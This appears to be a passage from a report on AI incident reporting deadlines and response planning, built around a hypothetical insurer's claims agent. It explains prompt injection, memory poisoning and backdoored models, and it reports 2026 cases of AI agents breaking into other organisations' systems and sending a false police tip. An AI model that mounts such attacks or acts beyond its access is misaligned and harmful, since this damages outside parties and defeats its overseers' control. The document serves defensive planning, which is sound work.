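In Australia, by contrast, CPS 234 requires an insurer to tell the regulator, APRA, within 10 business days of finding a material security weakness that it doesn't expect to fix in good time, even if nobody has exploited it. An Australian insurer that relied on Langflow in January 2026, when CVE-2026-0768 became public without a patch, might have had to report the weakness unless it could take its Langflow server offline or protect it some other way.

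### What model developers must report

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires their developers to run adversarial tests, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

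"Without undue delay" is vague, so the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Developers who sign it agree to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show compliance with the Act another way.

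SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU figure. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

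New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final text shares some key definitions with California's law but differs elsewhere. One difference is the reporting deadline, which *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) gives as 72 hours after the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report goes to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. Pellworth's reports under Part 500 will go to the same department.

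No comparable federal law exists, but Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.

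The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the ones that the White House published in December:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

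A company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty or reporting deadline. The White House task force behind it has nonetheless told AI companies that it won't tolerate late notification. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's 120 days, counted from 15 October, end on 12 February 2027.

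### The reporting clocks

Each law's reporting deadline runs from a different event, which matters as much as the number of hours allowed. A company can become aware of an incident on Monday, decide it is serious on Tuesday and decide it is material to investors on Friday.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, exploited flaw | Manufacturer | Learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround |
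| CRA, severe incident | Manufacturer | Learns of an incident that affects its product's security | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the second |
| NIS2 | Essential and important operators | Learns of a significant incident | CSIRT or national authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the second |
| DORA | Financial firms | Classifies an incident as major | Financial supervisor | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 after learning of it; update 72 hours after the first report; final report one month after the latest update |
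| GDPR | Whoever controls the personal data | Learns of a breach that may put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (with the delayed rules) | Provider | Learns of a serious incident that its system probably caused | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice | Developers who signed | Learns that its model was involved | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
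| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Discovers a critical safety incident | California's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, for imminent danger |
| RAISE (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Determines that a critical safety incident occurred | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Part 500 | Financial firms licensed in New York | Determines that a reportable incident occurred; pays a ransom | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment |
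| New York breach-notice law | Businesses with residents' private information | Discovers a breach | Affected residents and state agencies | 30 days for residents |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Decides that an incident is material | Public filing | 4 business days |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure in 16 sectors | Reasonably believes that an incident occurred; pays a ransom | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment |
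| CPS 234 | Australian financial firms | Learns of a material incident; finds a weakness it can't fix soon | APRA | 72 hours; 10 business days |

CIRCIA is in the table because Pellworth should prepare for it. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes the planned reporting duty as covering a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors. Financial services is one of them, so an insurer of Pellworth's size may well have to comply.

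### A break-in at Pellworth's gateway

Suppose a stranger uses a made-up token to get into the gateway and copies its log of customers' questions, some of which include bank details. The times below are invented.

| Monday | What happens | Clock that starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Staff confirm that a stranger is using the gateway | DORA's outer limit of 24 hours | Tuesday 09:00 |
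| 11:00 | The team finds that the stranger copied customers' questions | GDPR, 72 hours; New York's breach-notice law, 30 days | Thursday 11:00; Wednesday, just over four weeks later |
| 13:00 | Pellworth classifies the incident as major | DORA, 4 hours | Monday 17:00 |
| 14:00 | The lawyers conclude that New York's rule applies | Part 500, 72 hours | Thursday 14:00 |
| 16:30 | Pellworth sends its first DORA report | DORA's update, 72 hours | Thursday 16:30 |

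DORA sets the first deadline, on Monday afternoon, when the team will still be trying to lock the intruder out. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and a malicious intruder has gained access that may lead to a loss of data. The team can classify this one quickly because the gateway supports claims handling, which is a critical service. If a deadline falls at a weekend, most insurers are allowed to wait until noon on the next working day, but many banks are not.

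Part 500 also requires Pellworth to report an incident to the financial regulator if it has to notify any other government body about it. Pellworth must tell New York's attorney general about the stolen bank details, so it must report to the regulator too. Waiting until 14:00 for the lawyers' conclusion is risky, because the regulator could say that Pellworth knew enough at 11:00. The safe course is to send both 72-hour reports by 11:00 on Thursday.

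If Pellworth pays the intruder a ransom at noon on Wednesday, New York requires notice by noon on Thursday and an explanation of the payment within 30 days.

Several reporting deadlines don't apply to Pellworth. It did not develop the models, so it isn't covered by SB 53, RAISE or Article 55 of the AI Act. Its agent isn't a high-risk system and its shares aren't listed, so it also avoids the deadlines for high-risk systems and listed companies. CIRCIA's rule isn't final. The CRA's deadline applies to the maker of the gateway. If Pellworth tells that company at 10:00 on Tuesday that somebody has exploited a new flaw in its product, the company has until 10:00 on Wednesday to warn the CSIRT and ENISA.

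The result changes if there was no intruder and the agent merged two customers' records by mistake, then sent one customer's details to the other. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure, so its reporting deadline applies unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. DORA covers unplanned events that damage data, with or without an attacker, though one mix-up is probably too small to count as a major incident. Part 500 defines a cybersecurity event as an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to disrupt or misuse it, so a malfunction probably doesn't count. Pellworth may therefore need to file its first reports before it knows whether it was attacked, and correct them later.

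### Which laws require an exercise

| Requirement | Laws and standards |
|---|---|
| Explicit duty to test the response plan | Part 500, DORA and CPS 234, at least once a year; the EU's detailed rules for cloud companies and managed service providers, at planned intervals; NIST 800-53, for US agencies' more important systems |
| Implied, because the company must check that its measures work | NIS2 itself; GDPR |
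| Tests of the model or product, but no exercise for the people who respond | AI Act; EU code of practice; CRA |
| No exercise mentioned | SB 53; RAISE; CIRCIA; the White House accord; CISA's patching directive |

Part 500 is the clearest about who must take part in testing. A company must test its plan with all the staff and managers who are critical to the response, and revise the plan as necessary. If Pellworth's plan relies on the finance director to stop claim payments, an exercise with only its three security staff would not comply. The smallest firms are exempt.

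None of the explicit duties requires a tabletop exercise. One would normally satisfy part of each duty, but it can't fully satisfy all of them. Part 500 also requires a yearly test of whether the company can restore its data from backups, and DORA requires tests of switching to backup systems. These tests have to be run on real machines. DORA also requires firms that supervisors select to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. A home insurer with 400,000 customers may not be selected.

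A company can meet all of these duties without rehearsing an AI incident. A yearly ransomware drill would probably satisfy an inspector, but it would teach Pellworth little about responding to an agent that redirects payments. New York's Department of Financial Services advised in October 2024 that response plans should cover incidents involving AI, but the advice added no new requirements. Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that not many organisations have updated their plans for such incidents.

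### Whether the AI Act covers incidents during model testing

During 2026, models from several developers broke into other companies' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Gemini model that entered three real companies' systems after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about similar incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

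Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. A developer can argue that this exemption covers a safety test on an unreleased model.

The same article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and a model that has broken into a real company is plainly outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Nobody planned for these models to leave the laboratory, so the definition fits them badly.

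A better argument against the exemption is that it ends when the model goes on the market, so a developer who was testing a model that customers could already use can't rely on it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. On that view, a developer's duty to manage risks can cover tests before release. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and the argument is weakest for a model that the developer never releases.

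Even if the Act applies, it may not have required anyone to report these incidents, because a break-in that kills nobody, damages nothing and exposes no personal data may not count as a "serious incident". The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is broader because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission may find it easier to argue that a developer protected or supervised its model badly than that it failed to report an incident.

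None of this changes the reporting duties of the company that the model breaks into. If a laboratory's escaped agent copied Pellworth's customer records, Pellworth would face the same reporting deadlines under DORA, the GDPR and Part 500 as if a criminal had copied them.

### Whether overlapping reports get in the way

In the example above, Pellworth owes four reports by Thursday afternoon. If each takes three hours from someone who understands the incident, the reports will take 12 of the 96 hours that three people work in four eight-hour days, or an eighth of the team's time. The first report is the most disruptive because it is due while the intruder may still be inside.

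Larger operators have the same complaint. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says a US Government Accountability Office panel heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* lists objections to the draft CIRCIA rule, including that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and do little to align existing rules.

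The people who make this argument would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in fewer of them, and they offer little data on how much response time the reports take. Requiring reports also makes sense because CISA can warn other companies about an attack only if somebody tells it, and many incidents have gone unreported under the voluntary system. The case for fewer forms is stronger than the case for longer deadlines, because a late warning is of little use.

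Governments have accepted part of the complaint. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed creating a single entry point for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and other laws, and extending the GDPR deadline from 72 hours to 96. Pellworth can't plan on either change until it becomes law.

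CIRCIA lets a company skip a report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. This exception may help a bank with a federal regulator, but it doesn't cover Pellworth's report to the New York Department of Financial Services, which is a state agency.

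## Writing a response plan for AI incidents

A response plan sets out, before an incident, what evidence staff should save and who is allowed to stop the agent. Without this, Pellworth can't limit the damage or explain what happened in the reports it owes regulators. Most of its existing plan for ransomware and stolen passwords still applies when a model is involved, but the parts on detection, evidence, containment and recovery need changes.

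### Four guides and how they differ

The most practical starting point is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). It sets out roles, log fields and sample playbooks, each with step-by-step instructions for one kind of incident. CoSAI has more than 40 industry partners, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025).

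Three other guides cover some of the same topics. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's general guide, SP 800-61 revision 3. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who know little about AI. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is mostly about concepts and leaves detailed procedures for later publications.

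| | CoSAI | Nelson and colleagues | OWASP | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Attacks, and failures such as bias or an agent's unexpected actions | A threat to systems or data "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or security policy | Any AI behaviour with unintended, harmful or riskier results | AI behaviour that breaks ethical or safety norms beyond the accepted risk |
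| Who may stop the system | The incident commander | Whoever the organisation's policy names | The model governance lead | Eventually, an AI that judges incidents |
| Containment | Depends on how the system is built | The organisation sets its own criteria | Faster and broader for severe incidents | The smallest part possible |

The definitions determine which events trigger the plan. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer. OWASP counts this as an AI incident, but it might not have triggered a plan based only on NIST's definition.

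Revision 3 of NIST's guide gives few instructions because Nelson and colleagues concluded that the details change too often to set down in one fixed document. It also replaces the previous four phases (preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; post-incident activity) with six broader functions. The AI Safety Institute wrongly attributes the four phases to revision 3, which presents them as the earlier model. CoSAI maps its advice to the new functions but arranges its workflow in the old phases. Pellworth can keep the old phases too, since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

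All four guides give expert advice, but no one has compared their methods in real incidents. Pellworth should judge each recommendation by whether it would work with a security team of three.

### Incident types and who decides

CoSAI sorts AI security incidents into five domains.

| Domain | CoSAI's types | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data, leaks, tampering with inputs | Someone steals the letters used to train a claims model |
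| Model | Theft, extraction of training data, hidden backdoors, inputs altered to fool the model | A downloaded model misbehaves when it reads a secret phrase |
| Deployment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful answers to harmless questions, unexpected actions by agents | A hidden instruction changes a bank account; the agent merges two customers by mistake |
| Infrastructure | Unauthorised access, abuse of a service, flaws in libraries | A stranger gets into the gateway |
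| User interaction | Malware or phishing written with AI, misleading output, cultural bias | A customer exploits a policy term that the chatbot invented |

The deployment domain includes both attacks and accidents, so staff can classify an incident before they know its cause. However, the framework's summary gives a different list of four groups, which includes two problems missing from the table: a gradual loss of accuracy and decisions that nobody can explain. Pellworth should add both. It should also take technique numbers from ATLAS itself, because CoSAI's case studies use numbers, such as AT1070, that don't follow ATLAS's numbering.

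CoSAI then divides the work among four roles. In the table below, the accountable person makes the decision and answers for it, and the responsible person does the work.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
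| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Talk to outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The third row could cause delay, because the engineer needs the commander's decision and the commander is supposed to consult a lawyer. OWASP suggests starting to contain a critical incident within 15 minutes, which leaves no time to find a lawyer at night. Pellworth should consult its lawyers now and write the result into the plan. Whoever is on call may switch off the agent or any of its tools without asking, and nobody may later criticise them for being too cautious. The incident commander and the head of claims must both approve switching the agent back on.

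OWASP's scoring can help the person on call decide how urgent an incident is. It rates five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) lists them as performance, data, availability, reputation and finance (rated together), and the effort needed to repair the damage. The highest rating becomes the score for the whole incident, so low ratings elsewhere can't mask a serious data leak. But a harmless fault that takes weeks to repair can also score 4, so Pellworth should leave repair effort out when deciding whom to wake up.

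### Detection

Responders can usually reproduce an ordinary software fault by repeating the input, but Microsoft points out that a model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow. Suppose Pellworth's chatbot misstates a policy limit 5% of the time. An analyst who checks a complaint by asking the question ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting ten correct answers. As in the tests with hostile emails, the analyst would need 59 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing the error.

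One bad answer may be a rare mistake, and it doesn't show that anyone attacked the system. The plan should therefore treat the system's answers and its actions differently. A single unexplained change to a bank account starts the response at once, because money may be about to leave the account. After an odd answer, an analyst saves the conversation, repeats the question and looks for similar complaints.

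Ordinary network alarms will miss many of these incidents. Meghnagi and colleagues note that when an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records only a normal, successful request. They recommend combining searches for known attack phrases, classifiers that judge what the sender of a message is trying to do, and alerts for unusual behaviour. One useful sign is a burst of refusals followed by an answer, which suggests somebody kept rewording a request until it worked.

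In OWASP's example of such an alert, the system suspends the key in use and notifies the person on call if one internet address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. A fraudster who sends Pellworth one email a day would never trigger it. A more reliable alarm would compare every change of bank account in the database with the list of changes that staff have approved. It wouldn't depend on how the attacker words the email, and it would also catch the agent's own mistakes.

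### Evidence to save

Because investigators can't rely on running the model again, they have to reconstruct events from logs.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, including Pellworth's standing instructions | What the agent was told to do | The log keeps only the customer's words |
| Retrieved passages, copied in full | Whether a document contained a hidden instruction | The log keeps only a link, and someone edits the document |
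| Tool calls, with the values sent and returned | What the agent read and changed | The log records only that a tool ran |
| The model's exact output | What the agent produced at the time | Someone runs the prompt again and saves that answer instead |
| Versions of the model, settings and tools | Whether an update caused the fault | The application uses a general model name |
| The agent's memory | Whether an instruction survived from an earlier conversation | Someone clears it to stop the attack |
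| User identity and a shared trace number | Which records belong to the same task | Each program numbers its records separately |

CoSAI recommends logging nearly all of these, along with response times and the amount of text processed, which can reveal someone copying data in bulk. It also suggests logging the model's confidence score, but Pellworth should treat that as optional because many hosted models don't provide one and a model can be wrong even when its score is high.

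The logs will contain customers' letters and bank details. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating them as a sensitive archive, with strict access, a time limit and masking where possible. Storage is a minor cost. If the agent handles 5,000 emails a day and each produces 100 kilobytes of logs, 90 days of logs take only 45 gigabytes. It is harder to decide how long the company can justify keeping personal data. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers an attack after three weeks. Logs kept for 30 days would just cover that, but not an incident that takes two months to find.

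**What a hosted provider keeps.** A provider may delete prompts after a fixed period, or keep none at the customer's request. It may also have records Pellworth never sees, such as which safety filter ran and when the serving software changed. Pellworth should find out from each contract what the provider keeps and for how long, how to stop it deleting records during an investigation, and how fast it must respond at night. Without such terms, an investigation can stall. The AI Safety Institute describes an invented case in which an agent ships goods in the middle of the night after reading a hidden instruction. The model's developer insists the model is normal, the company that supplied the agent reports an unexpected command, and the user never learns the cause.

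Staff should copy the evidence to a separate machine, record a hash of each file, and note who copied it and when. Nelson and colleagues accept that not every incident needs formal evidence handling, but a redirected payment could lead to a prosecution.

Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model used to help investigators read logs may refuse to analyse hostile text. They suggest having another model ready, such as an open-weight one on an isolated machine. CoSAI adds that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations. An instruction that worked on the claims agent could also work on the model summarising its logs, so the summarising model should have no tools and no access to live systems.

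### Containment

Shutting everything down is simple but may do more harm than the incident. The AI Safety Institute recommends isolating only as much of the system as is needed to stop the harm. To do that, Pellworth has to build separate switches in advance and know what each one leaves running.

| Step | What it stops | What it may not stop | What to save first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | The agent changing bank accounts | The agent's emails and other actions | Nothing |
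| Revoke a key | Anyone using that key, including a thief | Use of other stolen keys | A list of programs that use the key |
| Remove a document from search | The model retrieving it again | Copies, or notes the agent made from it | The document and its search entry |
| Roll back the model or its instructions | A fault that came with the last update | An attack that also works on the old version | The current version and settings |
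| Clear the agent's memory | Planted instructions that the agent rereads | The email or web page they came from | A full copy of the memory |
| Switch the agent off | All its actions | A thief who has copied its keys | Anything held only in the running program |

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. That is right for the last three steps, which can destroy evidence, but disabling a tool or revoking a key erases nothing. At Pellworth, the person on call should first disable the tool that changes bank accounts, then copy the memory and logs before clearing or rolling back anything.

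Memory needs particular care because one customer's conversation can affect another's. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone with no special access asks an agent harmless-looking questions. The agent stores false reasoning from those conversations and later uses it to answer other people. In one example, an agent working with medical records gave the wrong reasoning for a patient's treatment. Ending the attacker's session would not have helped, since the false reasoning was in the memory the agent used for everyone.

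For a simple chatbot, CoSAI's suggestions include lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. This is a weak measure because it makes answers more consistent, and an attack that usually works may then work every time.

The smallest step is best only if the staff know where the problem is. If they can't explain the change within an hour, Pellworth should switch the whole agent off. Suppose customers request 40 changes of bank account a day and each takes an employee ten minutes. Doing them by hand takes less than seven hours, about one person's working day, which costs little compared with a stolen claim payment.

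The AI Safety Institute would eventually leave such decisions to an AI that infers the cause and chooses what to isolate. This AI could act faster than a person, but it would have to read the attacker's text, so it might be open to the same attack. A fixed rule that disables the tool after any unapproved change is safer. Nelson and colleagues also support automatic containment, provided that staff can still choose and carry out steps by hand.

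### One playbook, step by step

CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection has these steps:

1. Scan users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack text.
2. If the scan finds nothing, stop.
3. If it finds something, work out how the text got in.
4. For a user's message, suspend the session and have a person review it. For retrieved web content, filter or remove the content. For the agent's configuration, take the agent offline and start a security review.
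5. Alert the security team, with the technical details.
6. Record the incident and close the playbook.

If Pellworth followed these steps after a hidden instruction changed a bank account number, the thief could still get the money. The scan looks for known attack text, so if the attacker used new wording, the staff would stop at step 2. An email from a stranger doesn't clearly fit any of the three routes in step 4. If the staff treated it like web content, they would remove the email without changing the agent or correcting the account number.

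This sample leaves out severity, recovery and communication, which CoSAI itself says a playbook should cover. Pellworth should start its version from the unexplained change, whether or not a scan finds anything. The next steps are to hold payments to every account the agent has changed recently, disable the tool, save the evidence and call the affected customers.

The sample is written in CACAO, a standard format that lets security software run playbooks automatically. It uses a "decision" step that isn't among the CACAO step types listed elsewhere in the framework, so Pellworth may have to correct the sample before any software accepts it.

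### Showing that a model or document store is clean

For a model on Pellworth's own servers, the team can compare the file's hash with the one in the inventory. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since Pellworth recorded the hash, but not that the file was safe to begin with. Tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because the testers don't know the phrase. If the team suspects a backdoor, it should replace the model with one from another source. The team can't check the hash of a hosted model, so it has to rely on the provider's answers and its own tests.

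A document store is easier to check if Pellworth keeps dated copies. The team picks a copy from before the earliest suspicious event and lists every document added or changed since. If the list has 180 documents and one is malicious, a random sample of 60 has only a one in three chance of including it, so the team should read all 180. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, because the attacker may have got in earlier than anyone thinks.

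Deleting a malicious document may not remove its text from the search system, which works from an index of processed copies of each passage. These copies can outlast the original, so another of CoSAI's playbooks includes a step to rebuild the index after staff have reviewed the suspect entries. The team should then search for the deleted text to confirm that it no longer appears. If Pellworth trains models on customers' messages, it also has to remove the attacker's text from the training data.

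The team then tests the repaired system as it would after an upgrade, using the attack that succeeded, variations on it and a set of ordinary requests. The ordinary requests matter because a new instruction or filter can change the model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, as Meghnagi and colleagues explain. The attack that succeeded should now fail 299 times in a row, as with the hostile emails earlier.

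Once the agent is clean, staff still have to repair the damage it did. OWASP includes decisions that relied on bad output when it measures how far an incident has spread. At Pellworth, that means listing every record the agent changed since the first suspicious event and checking each new bank account with the customer. The agent can then return in stages. In the first week it only reads emails, in the second it proposes changes for staff to make, and after that it gets its tools back.

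### When a company's own agent acts on someone else's system

Most response plans are written for attacks on the company, but in two incidents in 2026 the company's own agent was the intruder. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

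In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which had ended up in spam. Both incidents did little direct damage, and officials were angry mainly about the delay.

**Detection.** A company has to review its agent's outgoing actions itself, because it can't rely on outsiders to report them. Nobody in Philadelphia, for example, was likely to complain about a message in a spam folder. Pellworth's agent can't open web pages, but it can send emails, and it could cancel a builder's visit to one house instead of another. A daily list of every message it sends to anyone other than the customer concerned would let staff find such a mistake the next morning.

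**Ownership.** A response plan can easily miss an agent under test, because the people running the test are looking at the agent's score and the security team may be watching only the systems that customers use. Each agent in Pellworth's inventory, including test versions, needs a named person to read that daily list and a deputy to cover holidays.

**Notification.** Nelson and colleagues recommend telling affected outsiders as laws and contracts require. But a company has no contract with a stranger whose website its agent has entered, and the reporting laws may not cover an incident that does little harm. Pellworth should therefore make it a rule to tell the outsider within 24 hours of confirming what the agent did, even if the cause is still unknown. The message should give the exact time, the address or account the agent used, what it sent or copied, and the name of someone who can answer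 questions. The recipient can use the time and the text the agent sent to find a false entry among thousands of real ones.

The plan should record when the agent acted, when someone noticed, when the company understood what had happened and when it told the people affected. A single figure such as "two months" doesn't show which step was slow. The company needs better monitoring if nobody noticed the incident, and fewer approval steps if someone noticed but waited for permission to speak.

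Outsiders also need a way to reach Pellworth. Nelson and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs. Such a report should go to the person on call, not to a general customer service queue. Pellworth should also keep emergency contacts for the main AI developers, in case an agent from one of them turns up in its claims system.

### A separate plan or an annex

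OWASP makes the strongest case for a separate plan, calling a generic cyber plan "often insufficient" for AI because models depend on complicated data, give variable answers and can affect many other systems. AI incidents also involve different people, since a security analyst may not know how to roll back a model. Kumakaw's slides from Google's trust and safety team, *Expect the unexpected*, separate cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. A complaint about a chatbot's unfair answers might never reach a team that handles only cybersecurity.

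One reason to write an annex rather than a second plan is that nobody knows which kind of incident it is when the first call comes in. The AI Safety Institute expects many AI incidents to look like ordinary cyber incidents at first. With two plans, staff could lose time choosing between them or have two people in charge. Some incidents, such as a redirected claim payment, would fall under both. Two documents also need twice the upkeep, and one contact list is likely to go out of date.

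Despite their differences, these guides all favour building on existing processes. OWASP presents its guide as a complement to them, the AI Safety Institute describes its approach as an extension of them, and Meghnagi and colleagues advise against starting from scratch.

An organisation's size should determine whether it sets up a separate programme for AI incidents or adds to its existing response plan. OWASP recommends a dedicated programme, with its own testing team and incident managers in several regions, for any organisation that has more than 2,000 employees or works in a regulated sector. Pellworth would qualify because insurance is regulated, even though it has only three security staff. A separate programme makes sense for a company that trains its own models or runs dozens of agents, but Pellworth should add an annex of a few pages to its existing plan.

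The main plan keeps one incident commander, one contact list and one table of reporting deadlines. The annex adds what that plan lacks:

- the AI incident types, including harm without an attacker;
- who may switch off each agent, tool and model, and how;
- where the prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls and memory are, and how long they last;
- what each provider keeps and whom to call there;
- the tests an agent must pass before it returns;
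- the rule for telling outsiders what an agent has done.

The first page of the main plan also needs a question on whether a model or agent could have caused the incident or been affected by it. If the answer is yes or "don't know", the staff open the annex. They should rehearse moving from the main plan to the annex, because the handover may not work if nobody has tried it.

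## Designing and running a tabletop exercise

Pellworth's annex lists the people who may switch off the agent, but none of them has ever used the annex. In a tabletop exercise, they can try it in an afternoon by talking through an invented incident, without risking a real claim payment.

Two general methods help with the planning. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) sets out NIST's method, which covers exercises within a single organisation. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is a US government method for emergencies of every kind. Neither is about AI, which makes little difference to organising the meeting but means the scenario needs more thought.

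### Objectives and scenario

Two or three objectives are enough for a tabletop exercise. In a two-hour discussion, three objectives get 40 minutes each, while six get only 20. An observer should be able to tell whether the team met each objective, so "raise awareness of AI risk" is not a suitable one.

Good objectives often start as questions that managers can't answer. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit and security, suggests asking who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast. Jamie Norton, the security chief at Australia's securities regulator, adds whether the organisation could explain an AI incident to regulators or customers. Pellworth might turn these questions into three objectives:

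- The person on call decides to disable the bank account tool within ten minutes of hearing about an unexplained change, without asking for permission.
- The team can say where the agent's prompts, retrieved passages and tool calls are, and who can copy them.
- Somebody notices DORA's four-hour deadline and starts the report before it passes.

The scenario should come from Pellworth's own ranked list of attacks, because the company has already decided that those attacks could work against it. The hidden instruction in a customer's email is the obvious choice. More dramatic attacks in the news may be less suitable. For example, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. AI was the attacker's tool, not the target, so the staff could follow Pellworth's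 ordinary plan without opening the annex.

The first thing the participants hear should be a symptom. If the invitation is titled "prompt injection exercise", they will know the cause before they start. If the scenario opens with a customer ringing to ask where a claim payment went, the participants have to consider an attack, a mistake by the agent and a fraud unrelated to AI. The organiser should write down the true cause beforehand so that every later answer is consistent with it.

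The organiser should also ask an engineer what evidence Pellworth would have in a real incident. If its logs contain only links to retrieved documents, the facilitator shouldn't hand out the full text of a malicious one, because the team would then solve the exercise with records it wouldn't otherwise have.

### Who attends

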